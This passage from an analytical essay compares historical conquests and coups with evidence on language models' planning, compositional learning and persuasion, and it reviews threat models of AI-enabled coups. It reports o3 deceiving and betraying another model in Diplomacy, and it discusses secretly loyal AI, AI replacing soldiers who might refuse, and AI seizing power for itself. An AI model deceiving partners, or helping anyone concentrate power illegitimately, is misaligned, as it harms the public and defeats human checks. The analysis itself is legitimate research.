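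These results seem compatible. Officers everywhere have known for decades how a coup works, so they learn little about method from another one abroad, though they may learn more about the consequences. Chin and Wright report that a third of self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1946 took place in the past decade. They suspect this is partly because democracies have become less willing to punish the people responsible.

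Defenders also learn from past coups, and South Korea offers unusually good evidence of this. Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* (2025) describes how people rushing to the Assembly remembered a young woman's voice echoing through Gwangju on the night the army retook the city in 1980. In 1993 the government began to purge Hanahoe, the secret society of officers behind Chun's rise. Chun went to prison in the 1990s. Kwak and other officers probably had his fate in mind when they judged their orders illegal, although this is an inference. These lessons did not prevent Yoon from filling several key security posts with men from his old high school, much as Chun had relied on Hanahoe. GIGA, a German research institute, still considers such partisan networks a danger.

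The opposition had also seen warning signs. In September 2024 opposition politician Kim Min-seok said the government was preparing martial law, citing similar preparations during the crisis over Park Geun-hye. Yoon's office called the claim groundless. When Yoon declared martial law three months later, opposition members already knew their best chance of stopping it was to reach the Assembly and vote.

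## What the cases share and where they differ

Yoon Suk Yeol and his defence minister copied old documents more directly than any of the successful actors did, and they failed within hours, so knowing the precedents was not enough. The other actors had also seen, done or read about most of their steps, but they differed in what they added and in how they chose the order of the steps.

| Case | Main steps | Where the steps came from | What was new | How the actors found the order | Background conditions |
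|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Founding a town, winning allies, holding Moctezuma, besieging the city | The Caribbean, the Canaries, Granada | The scale, and a prefabricated fleet on a lake | Trial and feedback, then prediction for the siege | Resentful tributaries, a rival state, later smallpox |
| Peru, 1532–36 | Ambush, ransom, client rulers | Caribbean practice, Iberian ransom custom, probably Mexico | The scale | Partly a template, then trial and feedback | Epidemic and civil war |
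| Indian Ocean, 1507–15 | Taking and fortifying ports | Portuguese campaigns in Morocco | Trying to control an ocean's trade | Targets chosen in advance, repeated attempts | Local disputes, weak fleets |
| Bengal, 1756–65 | Replacing nawabs, taking revenue, accepting the diwani | Wars in southern India, Mughal offices | A company taxing about 20 million people | Partly a template, then trial and feedback | A divided court, an efficient tax system |
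| Iran, 1953 | Propaganda, royal decrees, arrests, crowds | Earlier CIA operations, Iranian politics | Publicising the decrees after the first failure | Written prediction, then improvisation | Oil embargo, a quarrel over the army |
| Twitter, 2022 | Quiet share purchases, a bid, a merger | Earlier buyouts and court cases | Little | Known procedures, adjusted to events | No rival bidder |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Dismissal, then a staff revolt and a return | Ordinary board powers | Nearly all the staff threatening to join a partner company | The board planned the vote, and both sides then improvised | Dependence on staff and on Microsoft |
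| South Korea, 2024 (failed) | Martial law, troops sent to parliament | Decrees of 1972 and 1980, a 2017 plan | A ban on the Assembly's activities | A template with adjustments | Public memory of 1980 |
| Florida, 1528 (failed) | March inland, hostage-taking | Mexico and the Caribbean | The setting | Apparently a loose template | No central state to capture |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 (failed) | Hiring mercenaries, buying arms | Earlier mercenary coups | Little | Planned ahead but barely begun | A government with foreign warning |

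The column on how the actors found the order of steps is the least certain, especially for the sixteenth-century cases, because few documents written before the outcome survive from that period.

### Moves that recur

Most of the winners found people who already resented whoever was in charge. Cortés had Tlaxcala, Pizarro had Huascar's relatives, Clive had Mir Jafar and the bankers, and the CIA had royalist officers. Narváez won over nobody in Florida, and Yoon apparently acted without his own party's leaders. Musk needed no discontented insiders because he could pay the shareholders.

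Calling these alliances the conqueror's move may be misleading. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reports that Restall now regards even the phrase "native allies" as too centred on the Spaniards, because local leaders often formed the alliances. Stefan Rinke, another historian Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans.

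Nearly everyone in these cases also hid their aims. Cortés posed as Moctezuma's friend, Pizarro offered to fight Atahualpa's enemies, and Clive showed Omichund a false treaty. But hiding a plan from opponents usually means hiding it from helpers too. Yoon's commanders could not tell the air controllers why they needed to fly over Seoul, and OpenAI's directors gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice. Deception matters less once the conflict is open, as it was at Buxar and during the siege of Tenochtitlan, where each side knew what the other wanted.

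Capturing a ruler or an office helps only if people keep obeying whoever controls it. People did so for months in Mexico and for years in Bengal. In Florida, the Apalachee kept fighting after Narváez took a chief hostage, and OpenAI's staff refused to work under a replacement for Altman. Yoon already held the highest office, so he needed to silence parliament instead.

Capturing revenue decided the outcome only in Bengal, where taxes paid for soldiers who captured more revenue. Cortés used gold to win over some of Narváez's officers, and Pizarro collected one enormous ransom. Musk's lenders expected Twitter itself to repay $13 billion. The plotters in Iran and South Korea did not need to capture revenue, because the state already paid the soldiers they relied on.

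Cortés prepared his legal cover especially early. Elliott (1986), in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V*, explains that he had Velázquez add a clause to the expedition's instructions of October 1518 that let him respond to unforeseen events however best served God and the crown. He also knew the *Siete Partidas*, a thirteenth-century Castilian law code that allowed laws to be set aside only if all the good men of the land demanded it. On the Mexican coast he therefore seemed ready to return to Cuba, which provoked his soldiers, who hoped for gold and land, to demand that he stay. He could then claim that he was obeying the community. For similar reasons, the Company accepted a Mughal office and the CIA wanted the Shah's signature. Mann had no legal claim. In South Korea, Yoon had a claim that was legal in form, but his opponents had a stronger one, and the Assembly's vote gave the soldiers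 a reason to leave.

Both the winners and the losers made these moves. Among the losers, Narváez had a royal licence and a hostage, and Yoon had a decree and an army.

### Why familiar steps do not make a familiar plan

Suppose a planner knows twenty moves and wants a chain of eight. If moves can repeat, there are 20^8 possible chains, or about 26 billion. Considering them all at one per second would take about 800 years. If no move can repeat, there are 125,970 ways to choose the eight and 40,320 orders for each choice, which still makes about 5 billion chains.

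Many of these make no sense. For example, nobody can rule through a captive before capturing him. On the other hand, "win an ally" doesn't specify which ally, and Cortés's war would have been very different if his main ally had been Cholula instead of Tlaxcala. So Felin is right that a stock of known moves is not a plan, and that something has to select a chain. The three ways of selecting one differ greatly in how much work they leave.

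Copying a template leaves the fewest plans to consider. If an actor copies a chain of eight moves and replaces one with another from the list of twenty, there are only 152 variants. Replacing two gives 10,108.

Trial and feedback also reduces the number of judgements an actor has to make. An actor who sees the result of each move before choosing the next compares twenty options eight times. That takes 160 judgements, rather than the 26 billion needed to compare every eight-move sequence in advance. This works only if the actor survives the mistakes.

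Prediction takes by far the most work, because other people respond. If they can react to each of the eight steps in three ways, a single chain can unfold in 3^8, or 6,561, different ways. A planner can avoid most of this work by predicting something less detailed, such as whom the army will support if it has to choose.

### What selected the order in each case

South Korea is the clearest case of following a template, since Kim Yong-hyun drafted the decree from earlier ones. Both sides in the Twitter takeover also followed established procedures, which their lawyers knew well. The evidence for Peru is weaker, because Pizarro could have learned to seize a ruler without Cortés's example.

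In Bengal, Clive had a template for only some of the steps. Vaghi (2014), in *Fear as a Political Instrument*, writes that Clive took Dupleix as his model and learned from him that Europeans could conquer India. *Nabob Game*, an encyclopedia article, takes nearly the opposite view, that nothing in the French experience prepared Clive for his next step in Bengal. The two views can be reconciled, because Clive had learned from the southern wars how to back a claimant and take payment in revenue, but not when to march on Murshidabad or whether to trust Mir Jafar.

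Clive was still working this out days before Plassey. Sushil Chaudhury's *The Road to Plassey*, in The Daily Star, traces his doubts through the Company's records. On 11 June the committee at Calcutta debated whether to wait for Mir Jafar's plan of operations, and decided to march without one. Clive reached Katwa on 19 June and stopped there for two days because Mir Jafar had sent him so little information. He told the committee that he would not cross the river unless Mir Jafar joined him. If he could get enough grain, he would stay at Katwa until the rains ended and look for another ally, perhaps the Marathas (a powerful confederacy to the west), the raja of Birbhum or the emperor's chief minister in Delhi. He was still undecided on 21 June, two days before he fought the battle.

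Chaudhury takes the letters as evidence that the British were determined to depose the nawab with or without Mir Jafar. The letters support this, but they also show how little Clive had decided about how to do it. Elliott describes something similar in Mexico. He thinks that from Easter Sunday 1519 Cortés had a single objective, to reach Moctezuma and make him accept the rulers of Castile as his overlords, while almost everything else was uncertain. Someone with a fixed aim can change the steps many times and still seem afterwards to have followed a plan.

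The Spaniards in Peru, Albuquerque at Goa and Hormuz, the Company after 1757 and the plotters in Tehran after 15 August all relied largely on trial and feedback. Both sides at OpenAI did the same after the board announced Altman's dismissal.

The best evidence that someone predicted an outcome is a record written beforehand. Clive foresaw in 1759 that the Company could rule Bengal, and the CIA's planners foresaw which side the Iranian army would prefer, but neither got the steps right. Cortés did better with the siege fleet, which he described to the king long before his men launched it. This part of his campaign depended more than the others on timber, porters and canals, which are easier to predict than rivals and allies.

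McBride and Felin expect language models to be bad at predicting long chains of steps. If the cases are representative, nearly everyone who has seized power had the same weakness.

### The arithmetic of chains

A long chain looks fragile even when each step is likely to work. If eight independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is only 43% (0.9^8). Different assumptions change the result a great deal.

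| Assumption about eight steps that each succeed 90% of the time | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, no second tries | 43% |
| One second try at each failed step, also at 90% | 92% |
| One second try at each failed step, at only 50% | 66% |
| A separate fallback chain with the same 43% chance | 68% |
| All steps succeed or fail together | 90% |
| No two steps ever fail in the same attempt | 20% |

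If each of the eight steps can be retried once at the same 90% odds, a step fails for good only 1% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 92% of the time (0.99^8). The second try is often harder, because opponents now know what is happening. But even a second try with a 50% chance of working raises the plan's chance of success by more than half, from 43% to 66%.

McBride's worry about errors piling up in long plans therefore applies most strongly to actors who get only one try. Albuquerque was able to return to Goa and Hormuz because he had ships to retreat to, and the Tehran plotters were able to try again within days because the CIA had hidden Zahedi. Mann had no such refuge. Clive's search for other allies is a documented fallback, though he never had to test it.

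Real steps are not independent either. On 11 June the committee at Calcutta feared that if the nawab discovered the secret, he would get rid of Mir Jafar and the Company would have to fight the whole country alone. A single leak could therefore have ruined the whole plan, and this nearly happened. Around 9 June the nawab had dismissed Mir Jafar as paymaster, and loyal advisers urged the nawab to attack him immediately. The nawab made peace instead, and Mir Jafar swore on the Koran to fight for him. Jean Law, who ran the French factory at Kasimbazar, thought the British would probably not have dared to advance if the nawab had arrested Mir Jafar and the bankers.

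In Florida, the lack of an interpreter made it harder to find allies, food and information. Having several steps depend on one thing can also help an attempt. Once the royalists in Tehran had the radio station, the provinces followed with little further effort.

The bottom two rows of the table show the extremes. If all the steps depend on one condition, such as the army's loyalty, the chain succeeds whenever that condition holds, or 90% of the time. If no two steps ever fail together, the chances of failure add up to 80%, so the chain succeeds 20% of the time. If we know only that each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance for the whole chain could be anywhere between 20% and 90%.

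About half of open coup attempts succeed. If a coup were a chain of eight independent steps, each step would need to succeed roughly 92% of the time to produce that rate. The 92% figure is not an estimate of how reliable such steps are, because most plotters who expect to fail never start. Still, the success rate of coups means that a calculation like 0.9^8, with made-up numbers for each step, is weak evidence that long plans can't work.

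### Steps small enough to be familiar

One objection to this approach is that a historian can break any event into familiar steps by making the steps small enough. Every conquest, for example, consists of people walking, talking and fighting. If conquerors used familiar steps only in this sense, we can't learn anything about planning from that fact.

The best reply is to divide the events into the units that the actors themselves used. Spaniards in the Caribbean knew how to found a town in proper legal form, the *requerimiento* was an official text, and martial law decrees were on file in Seoul. Nobody had to invent these units afterwards. Some steps are new even at this level, so the test does not count every step as familiar. Martin Lipton's poison pill was a new step in company takeovers, although he built it from older financial parts.

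That reply doesn't entirely remove the problem, because how original Cortés looks depends partly on how specifically one describes his steps. In 1519, "capture the ruler" was a familiar step, but "capture the ruler of a large island city and live there as his guest" was not.

But dividing the steps further doesn't make planning easier. If each of the eight steps is split into two, again chosen from twenty known moves, the number of possible chains rises from 26 billion to about 650 billion billion. The smaller steps are more familiar, but choosing the right sequence is much harder. At the other extreme, an actor who can copy a whole conquest has one large step and hardly any choices to make. The objection still allows a fairly modest claim, that people who seized power seldom had to invent a step at the level at which they were planning, though they still had to combine the steps.

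### Plans that appear only afterwards

Retelling can also make improvisation look like a plan, as Covey shows for the ambush at Cajamarca. The earliest accounts stressed that Pizarro was spreading Christianity and serving his king. By the 1600s Spanish writers treated his survival as a miracle, and by the 1700s the crown was claiming that Charles V had been Atahualpa's heir. Jared Diamond's bestseller *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) presented the ambush as an example of Europe's decisive advantages. Covey also reports that Atahualpa's men found the Spaniards hiding in the buildings before the attack. Atahualpa ordered them to come out and demanded compensation for what they had plundered, but he stayed in the square. These events fit badly with all of those accounts.

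The evidence for Cortés's foresight has a similar weakness. Elliott thinks it perfectly conceivable that Cortés never wrote the lost letter in which he supposedly announced that he would capture Moctezuma. Some historians also doubt that he took Moctezuma prisoner as early as he said. Elliott calls the surviving letter from Veracruz "a brilliant piece of special pleading", so he seems a little too confident about what Cortés had in mind on Easter Sunday.

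Clive's letters of 19 and 21 June show how open the outcome at Plassey still looked to him, though he also had a reason to sound undecided. By asking the committee for instructions, he made sure that it would share the blame if he lost. But he wrote the letters before the battle, so he can't have adjusted them to fit the victory.

Dated documents like these are the best answer to the objection that hindsight creates the impression of planning. Some show real planning, including the clause in Cortés's instructions, his description of the brigantines and the CIA's papers from the spring of 1953. They are mostly evidence of foresight about aims, resources and loyalties, or about the next few steps. If the objection were right in every case, we would expect the early documents to show no planning. They show some, though much less than the later stories do.

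### Whether people learn to plan from each other

Some people who write about AI doubt that humans have a general ability to plan far ahead. According to one version, long-term planning is a collection of separate habits that people learn from each other. Most teenagers who compare universities are doing what people around them do at that age, and have not worked out which choice would best serve their goals. Startup founders learn from other founders to work hard, stay flexible and describe their lives as the pursuit of a goal. These habits look purposeful because people have spent thousands of years copying those who did well. People could hardly learn them from direct experience, the argument goes, because the results of a long plan arrive too late for the brain to connect them with the decision.

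Much of what the conquistadors did fits this description. The leader of a promising expedition would normally break with his governor, found a town and write to the king. The conquistadors also knew stories in which they could see themselves. Elliott retells an exchange, reported by Bernal Díaz, from just before the landing in Mexico. One of Cortés's friends recited lines from a ballad about Montesinos, an exile who enters the king's service to take revenge on the enemy who wronged him. Cortés answered with a line from another ballad, asking for the luck in battle that God gave to Roland. If Díaz remembered this correctly, the two men already knew a popular story that suggested how to get the better of Velázquez by serving the king directly.

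The view goes too far if it means that people never work anything out for themselves. Its support comes largely from introspection, and it doesn't easily explain the siege fleet, which Cortés designed for a problem he had just encountered. Someone can learn from others to look several moves ahead in chess and then do so in a position nobody has seen before. Five-year-olds still can't make plans with sub-plans or alternatives, and the ability develops fully only in adolescence, with fairly precise counterparts in the brain. That suggests imitation isn't the whole explanation, although a skill learned from others would also take years to develop.

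If planning consists mostly of learned habits, the gap between copying a plan and making one is smaller than McBride and Felin assume, and a system trained on human writing could pick up many of them. But others think evolution gave people an instinctive grasp of how to pursue distant goals, and that ordinary text contains too few examples of long tasks for a language model to learn it easily.

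## Whether language models can combine known moves into new plans

Researchers can test how much language models have learned about planning from text by putting them in unfamiliar situations and comparing their choices with people's. *Strategy Science* published two such tests in March 2026, in the same issue as McBride's argument that models drift towards the average of what people have written.

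### A business game with the names changed

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 language models run a fictional battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, about 80% of the company's revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a new one. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget that is always too small. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery. The new one needs several years of steady funding before it pays off, but can then grow very fast. The best players usually keep the old business profitable and make modest early investments in the new one.

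Business schools have used this game for years, so models' training data could include advice on how to win it. When Allen and McDonald asked six models about the game by name, four gave detailed advice that matched the teaching materials. So they renamed the company, the technologies and the customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six models gave any useful information about the game under its new name.

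Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year, weighted equally, and compared the scores with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts. Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the average student. Several models from around early 2025 did better than the average student, and OpenAI's o3-mini did best of all. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models from later in 2025 did worse than the average student. They made good profits but put too little into the new battery. GPT-5, for example, stopped all research on it because the work would take too long and didn't suit the current market.

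This looks like the bias towards the familiar that McBride and Felin would expect. But o3-mini, also a language model, mostly avoided it, so the bias can't simply follow from how such models work. The newer models may also have misunderstood the task, since nobody told the players what to maximise and profit is a sensible guess. Allen and McDonald checked this by telling the models to concentrate on the new technology. GPT-5 improved only slightly, while o3-mini overinvested and lost its job as manager early, so misunderstanding explains at most part of the result.

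The study includes no models from 2026, and its results for 2025 show how quickly the ranking can change. The game also has no opponent who reacts to the player. The designers programmed its competition in advance as news events and price pressure, so it tests foresight about a market rather than an enemy.

### Choosing the right precedent

Picking a precedent that fits is a separate skill from knowing many, as Narváez's hostage-taking in Florida showed. In *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) tested how well eight language models and 199 students at a French business school could pick fitting precedents.

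Each participant read two stories and then tried to solve a business problem that matched one of them, without knowing which. In the story about radiation treatment, the solution was to split a force into parts that converge on the target. The other story, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. Each model tried each problem 16 times with a hint that one of the stories might help and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 trials.

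With the hint, 9% of the students solved a problem about factories, which matched the radiation story, and 37% solved one about staff management, which matched the dolphins. The three models that reason step by step before answering solved 60% to 80%.

The models were worse at rejecting the wrong story than at finding the right one. Given the hint, students found only 20% to 40% of the valid matches, but they were right about 70% to 75% of the matches they claimed. Models found nearly all the valid matches but also claimed many false ones, though with the hint, the reasoning models' claims were nearly as accurate as the students'. The reasoning models' false analogies were also internally coherent, which makes them more dangerous to anyone relying on them.

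The models' success at finding matches may be overstated, because Sen and colleagues asked each model after the task whether it had used one of the stories, and a model can easily output a yes even if it hadn't. The newest models in the test also date from 2025. But the models' weakness matters for planning, because someone who finds a precedent for every move still has to decide which ones apply. Experienced people get this wrong too. After its operations in Iran and Guatemala, the CIA wrongly expected a similar one to work in Cuba.

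### Combining skills learned separately

It is hard to tell whether a large model has combined two ideas itself or reproduced the combination from its training data. Researchers therefore often teach small models individual skills, then test them on tasks that require a combination they were not trained on. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely.

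*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that a model can learn to combine known steps only if it can carry out each step separately and occasionally hits on a complete solution while practising. In experiments with three small models, some versions that had mastered every step still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. After training on a modest number of worked examples of combined steps, they sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

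A simple example shows how much depends on the occasional success. Suppose a model must choose a chain of eight moves from a list of twenty, and only one chain works. Suppose also that the model has the same chance of choosing correctly at each step and can make 1,024 attempts.

| Chance of choosing the right move at each step | Chance that one attempt gets all eight right | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts |
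|---|---|---|
| 5% (a blind guess) | 1 in 25.6 billion | 1 in 25 million |
| 25% | 1 in 65,536 | 1.6% |
| 40% | 1 in 1,526 | 49% |
| 50% | 1 in 256 | 98% |

Felin is right that blind search through the combinations is hopeless. But a model that picks the right move half the time will almost certainly find the working chain if it has somewhere to fail a thousand times, and it can then learn from that chain. To do this, it needs some sense of which moves are promising, but nothing like a complete theory of what causes what.

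Practising steps separately is a poor way for a model to learn to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained three small models on tasks such as editing a list of numbers. Some practised single operations, such as inserting a 4 at a given position. Others practised sequences, such as inserting one number, deleting another, inserting a third and then giving the final list. Practice on sequences helped with both kinds of task, but practice on single operations helped little with sequences. The gap was largest on tasks that required working along separate branches and merging the results. On longer problems of this kind, a model trained on single operations fell to almost zero accuracy, even though it made hardly any mistakes on the individual steps.

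He and colleagues attribute this partly to errors building up. An early mistake also puts the model in a situation it never met when practising single steps. History books mostly describe whole sequences, such as the conquest of Mexico from the landing to the siege. A language model trained on them has therefore processed many examples of moves being combined, as well as the individual moves, which should help if these results carry over to history.

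Reinforcement learning can also produce moves that were absent from the training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model on an artificial language in which they could check every step. One rule turned "ae" into "c", and another turned "bc" into "a". The model learned to combine the two rules in a single move, turning "bae" directly into "a". Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. Training Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, to simplify logic circuits had a similar effect.

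They also tried a simpler method, which kept only the successful attempts and trained the model to imitate them. It worked faster at first but then stalled. An attempt can reach the right answer despite containing an invalid step, and the model learns to imitate that step too. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps that are common in failures become rarer. Learning from famous conquerors is closer to imitation. The books are mostly about winners and include their luck and mistakes, and readers can't compare successes with failures from the same starting position because no two conquests began from the same one.

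Experiments disagree about whether reinforcement learning alone can get a model to start combining skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change a string of letters. Once it knew two functions *f* and *g*, reinforcement learning taught it to work out *g*(*f*(*x*)), the result of applying *f* and then *g*, for pairs it had never seen together. It could then handle chains of more than two functions, and the skill transferred to a different kind of task in which the model had learned only the single steps. Training it to predict the next word on the same data had none of these effects. But reinforcement learning on single functions did not help the model combine them, so it had to practise simple combinations first.

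*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that the same approach failed on chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless the model had already seen worked examples with two parts, in which case it extended the skill to the longer chains. Qu's account would explain the different results if the model in the string experiment sometimes got a combination right by chance and the algebra model never did.

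*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems based on Boden's distinction between kinds of creativity. The problems required a familiar method on a larger scale, two familiar methods together, or, harder still, a new approach. In a problem of the third kind, for instance, a model might learn to count the possible five-letter words by going through the cases one by one. The test then asked for a general formula, which is much easier to find by counting too many words and subtracting the invalid ones.

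Reinforcement learning on about a thousand problems made Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, much better at larger versions of some tasks. On one kind of logic puzzle, its accuracy on harder examples rose by 53 percentage points. But the model usually failed problems that required combining two methods, even after it had mastered each one separately, and it scored near zero on most problems that required a new approach.

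*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, had similarly found that models became much less accurate as tasks combined more steps. But Sun and colleagues deliberately left combined problems out of the training, and the later experiments show that small models can learn to combine steps with practice. None of these experiments shows that small models can learn to find new approaches through practice.

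### How far ahead models plan

A language model writes one word at a time, but it can prepare for a word it has not yet reached. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models on rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and the model would normally have ended the second with "sing". They changed the model's internal numbers at the end of the first line to favour rhymes in "-ight". The model then ended the second line with "light" and changed the words before it so that the line still made sense. Even models with a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, prepared in this way.

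In one test, language models didn't plan very far ahead. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had two small models write down 60 guesses of people's heights and measured how well each model's internal state predicted its later guesses. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. They improved as the list grew, and Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model settles on a plan as its own output makes up more of the text it is working from. A simpler explanation may be that the models always chose the most probable number, which often leads to repetition, and a repetitive list is easy to predict.

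Planning a few words ahead is very different from planning a seizure of power. For longer plans, current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and can use that text to compare options and consider how others might respond. This comes closer to counterfactual simulation, the skill that McBride and Felin think models lack. On Simmer, a planning benchmark from June 2026, simulating consequences in advance reduced the number of hidden failures in models' plans. But the method depends on how accurate the simulation is. Clive could not have simulated Plassey reliably, because two days beforehand he still didn't know what Mir Jafar would do.

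### Negotiation games and persuasion

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to the historical cases, because winning requires allies and often betrayal. Seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. They negotiate in private, their promises are not binding, and they reveal their moves at the same time.

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. A language model wrote its messages, and a separate program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. Its designers trained it on tens of thousands of games between people. General-purpose models can now play without such training. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every set up games between language models, and OpenAI's o3 was the most successful player, largely because it deceived the others. In one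 game it gained Claude Opus 4's support by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed it.

Clive's false treaty with Omichund worked in much the same way. But deceiving another language model may be much easier than deceiving a suspicious merchant, and these were only a few games. Diplomacy players also know the rules, the possible moves and everyone's forces, whereas Cortés didn't know that Tlaxcala would be willing to join him until he had fought it.

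Nearly every historical chain includes winning someone over, and there is strong evidence that AI can do this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors gave up only some money, whereas Mir Jafar risked his life and had his own reasons for wanting a new nawab. The study therefore shows that models can persuade people better than experts can, at least when the stakes are low, but it doesn't test whether they know whom to approach or when.

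### The proofs of autumn 2026

In his essay for Chatterji and colleagues, Felin supports his case against AI strategists with a thought experiment about a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the Earth moves around the Sun. Felin thinks the model would call Galileo's theory delusional, because nearly all its sources did, and would have no way to reason beyond them. Researchers in Zurich have since trained models only on text from before a fixed date, with the earliest cut-off in 1913. These models can be used to test whether a model can anticipate later developments it hasn't read about, but they are small, so their failures would be weak evidence about the largest current models.

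The proofs of autumn 2026 are better evidence, and they count heavily against Felin's general claim. AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October and the full Riemann hypothesis in November. No earlier text contained a proof of either, so a model could not have produced one by repeating what people often write. Reinforcement learning helps explain this, because it lets a model that starts by predicting common text learn from whatever succeeds, however rare it was in the training data.

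The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined well-known ideas at a very high level. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI also released in October, seems to go further. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. This assumes, as nearly all experts do, that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

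If we count Lipton's poison pill as a new step, we should count this construction as one too. The construction consists of familiar logical steps, but so does every proof, and the pill consisted of familiar financial parts. The small model in the OMEGA experiments almost never found a new approach, but that result does not describe what the best models can do in mathematics.

Political strategy lacks the clear feedback of mathematics. A plotter may wait years for a result and still not know which step mattered. Historians still disagree about what decided the outcome of the 1953 coup in Tehran. According to the introductory essay of the *Strategy Science* issue, AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, even if other tasks require deeper reasoning. On that view, success in mathematics is weak evidence of when models will become good at politics.

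Opponents also adapt, whereas a theorem doesn't change between attempts to prove it. By 1536 the Incas had learned to fight horsemen, and James Goldsmith found a way around the early poison pill three years after Lipton devised it. A plan that would have worked against the opponents described in a model's training data may fail against people who have read the same accounts.

To make up for the lack of feedback, Csaszar's essay for Chatterji and colleagues suggests building systems in which one AI agent proposes a plan, another argues against it and others simulate how rivals and customers would react. A model could then practise many times, but it would learn to beat the simulated rivals, and it would need real outcomes to test how closely they resemble actual rivals. Cicero's designers could compare their predictions with tens of thousands of recorded games played under the same rules.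 But the few hundred coup attempts on Powell and Thyne's list all took place in different circumstances, and many of the people involved knew about earlier attempts.

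## How a seizure of power by or with AI would differ from the historical cases

Cortés, Clive and Yoon Suk Yeol all depended on large numbers of people who could have refused to help them. AI could remove much of that dependence, which would make seizing power easier and past attempts a poorer guide to future ones.

### When machines replace soldiers and officials

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. It argues that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, but that a leader may no longer need their consent if AI does their work. The report identifies three dangers: AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of the law, somebody might secretly build such a loyalty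 into them, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable ones. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to seize power in these ways, even in established democracies.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that gave up power because much of society was unhappy and stopped cooperating, and the country could not function without them. He thinks such a government could replace those people if it had capable enough AI. Davidson also points out that military coups are very rare in mature democracies, while elected leaders sometimes remove the checks on their power step by step, as in Venezuela. These leaders need a broad coalition of supporters, and AI would make that less necessary. In the extreme case, robots would replace soldiers, and Davidson thinks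 American law might currently allow the government to program them simply to obey the president.

In Seoul, General Kwak told his troops not to enter the chamber, and the officers in charge of the airspace held up the helicopters because nobody would explain the flights. Machines built to obey would not have held back the troops or delayed the helicopters. They would also avoid the coordination problem that Singh describes, in which each soldier tries to guess what the others will do. If thousands of machines run the same model with the same instructions, they will probably all obey or all refuse.

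This also makes failures more alike. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that systems that rely on people are inherently less likely to fail all at once. It notes that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

A refusal could spread just as widely. Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*, a document on how it wants its models to behave. Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* reports that Anthropic compares Claude in that document to a soldier who declines to fire on peaceful demonstrators, and wants it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. If Anthropic succeeds in training Claude to do this, every copy would refuse, as Kwak did. But whoever controls the model could remove the refusal from every copy by retraining it.

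Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power with only a tenth of the machines secretly loyal, if the rest did nothing in a crisis. Whether inaction helps the plotter depends on which side needs the other machines to act. In Seoul, passive soldiers helped the Assembly because Yoon needed them to stop a vote.

About half of past coup attempts succeeded, and the plotters needed the cooperation of human soldiers. That success rate remains relevant while people still do most of the fighting and governing, but it would be little help in estimating a coup's chances in a country with an automated army.

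### People using AI and AI acting for itself

A president who seized power with AI would still have human motives and an office, so the historical cases would apply fairly well to everything except the helpers. An AI acting for itself would have no office or legal claim of its own, and its aims might be unlike those of any past plotter. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats the two as separate problems with some shared causes. Davidson thinks most of the ways people could seize power with AI would also be open to an AI acting for itself.

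*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that AI can shift power between people even when it does exactly what its operators intend. It adds that a concentration of power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone predicting a catastrophe also has to explain why courts, voters and other means of correction would fail.

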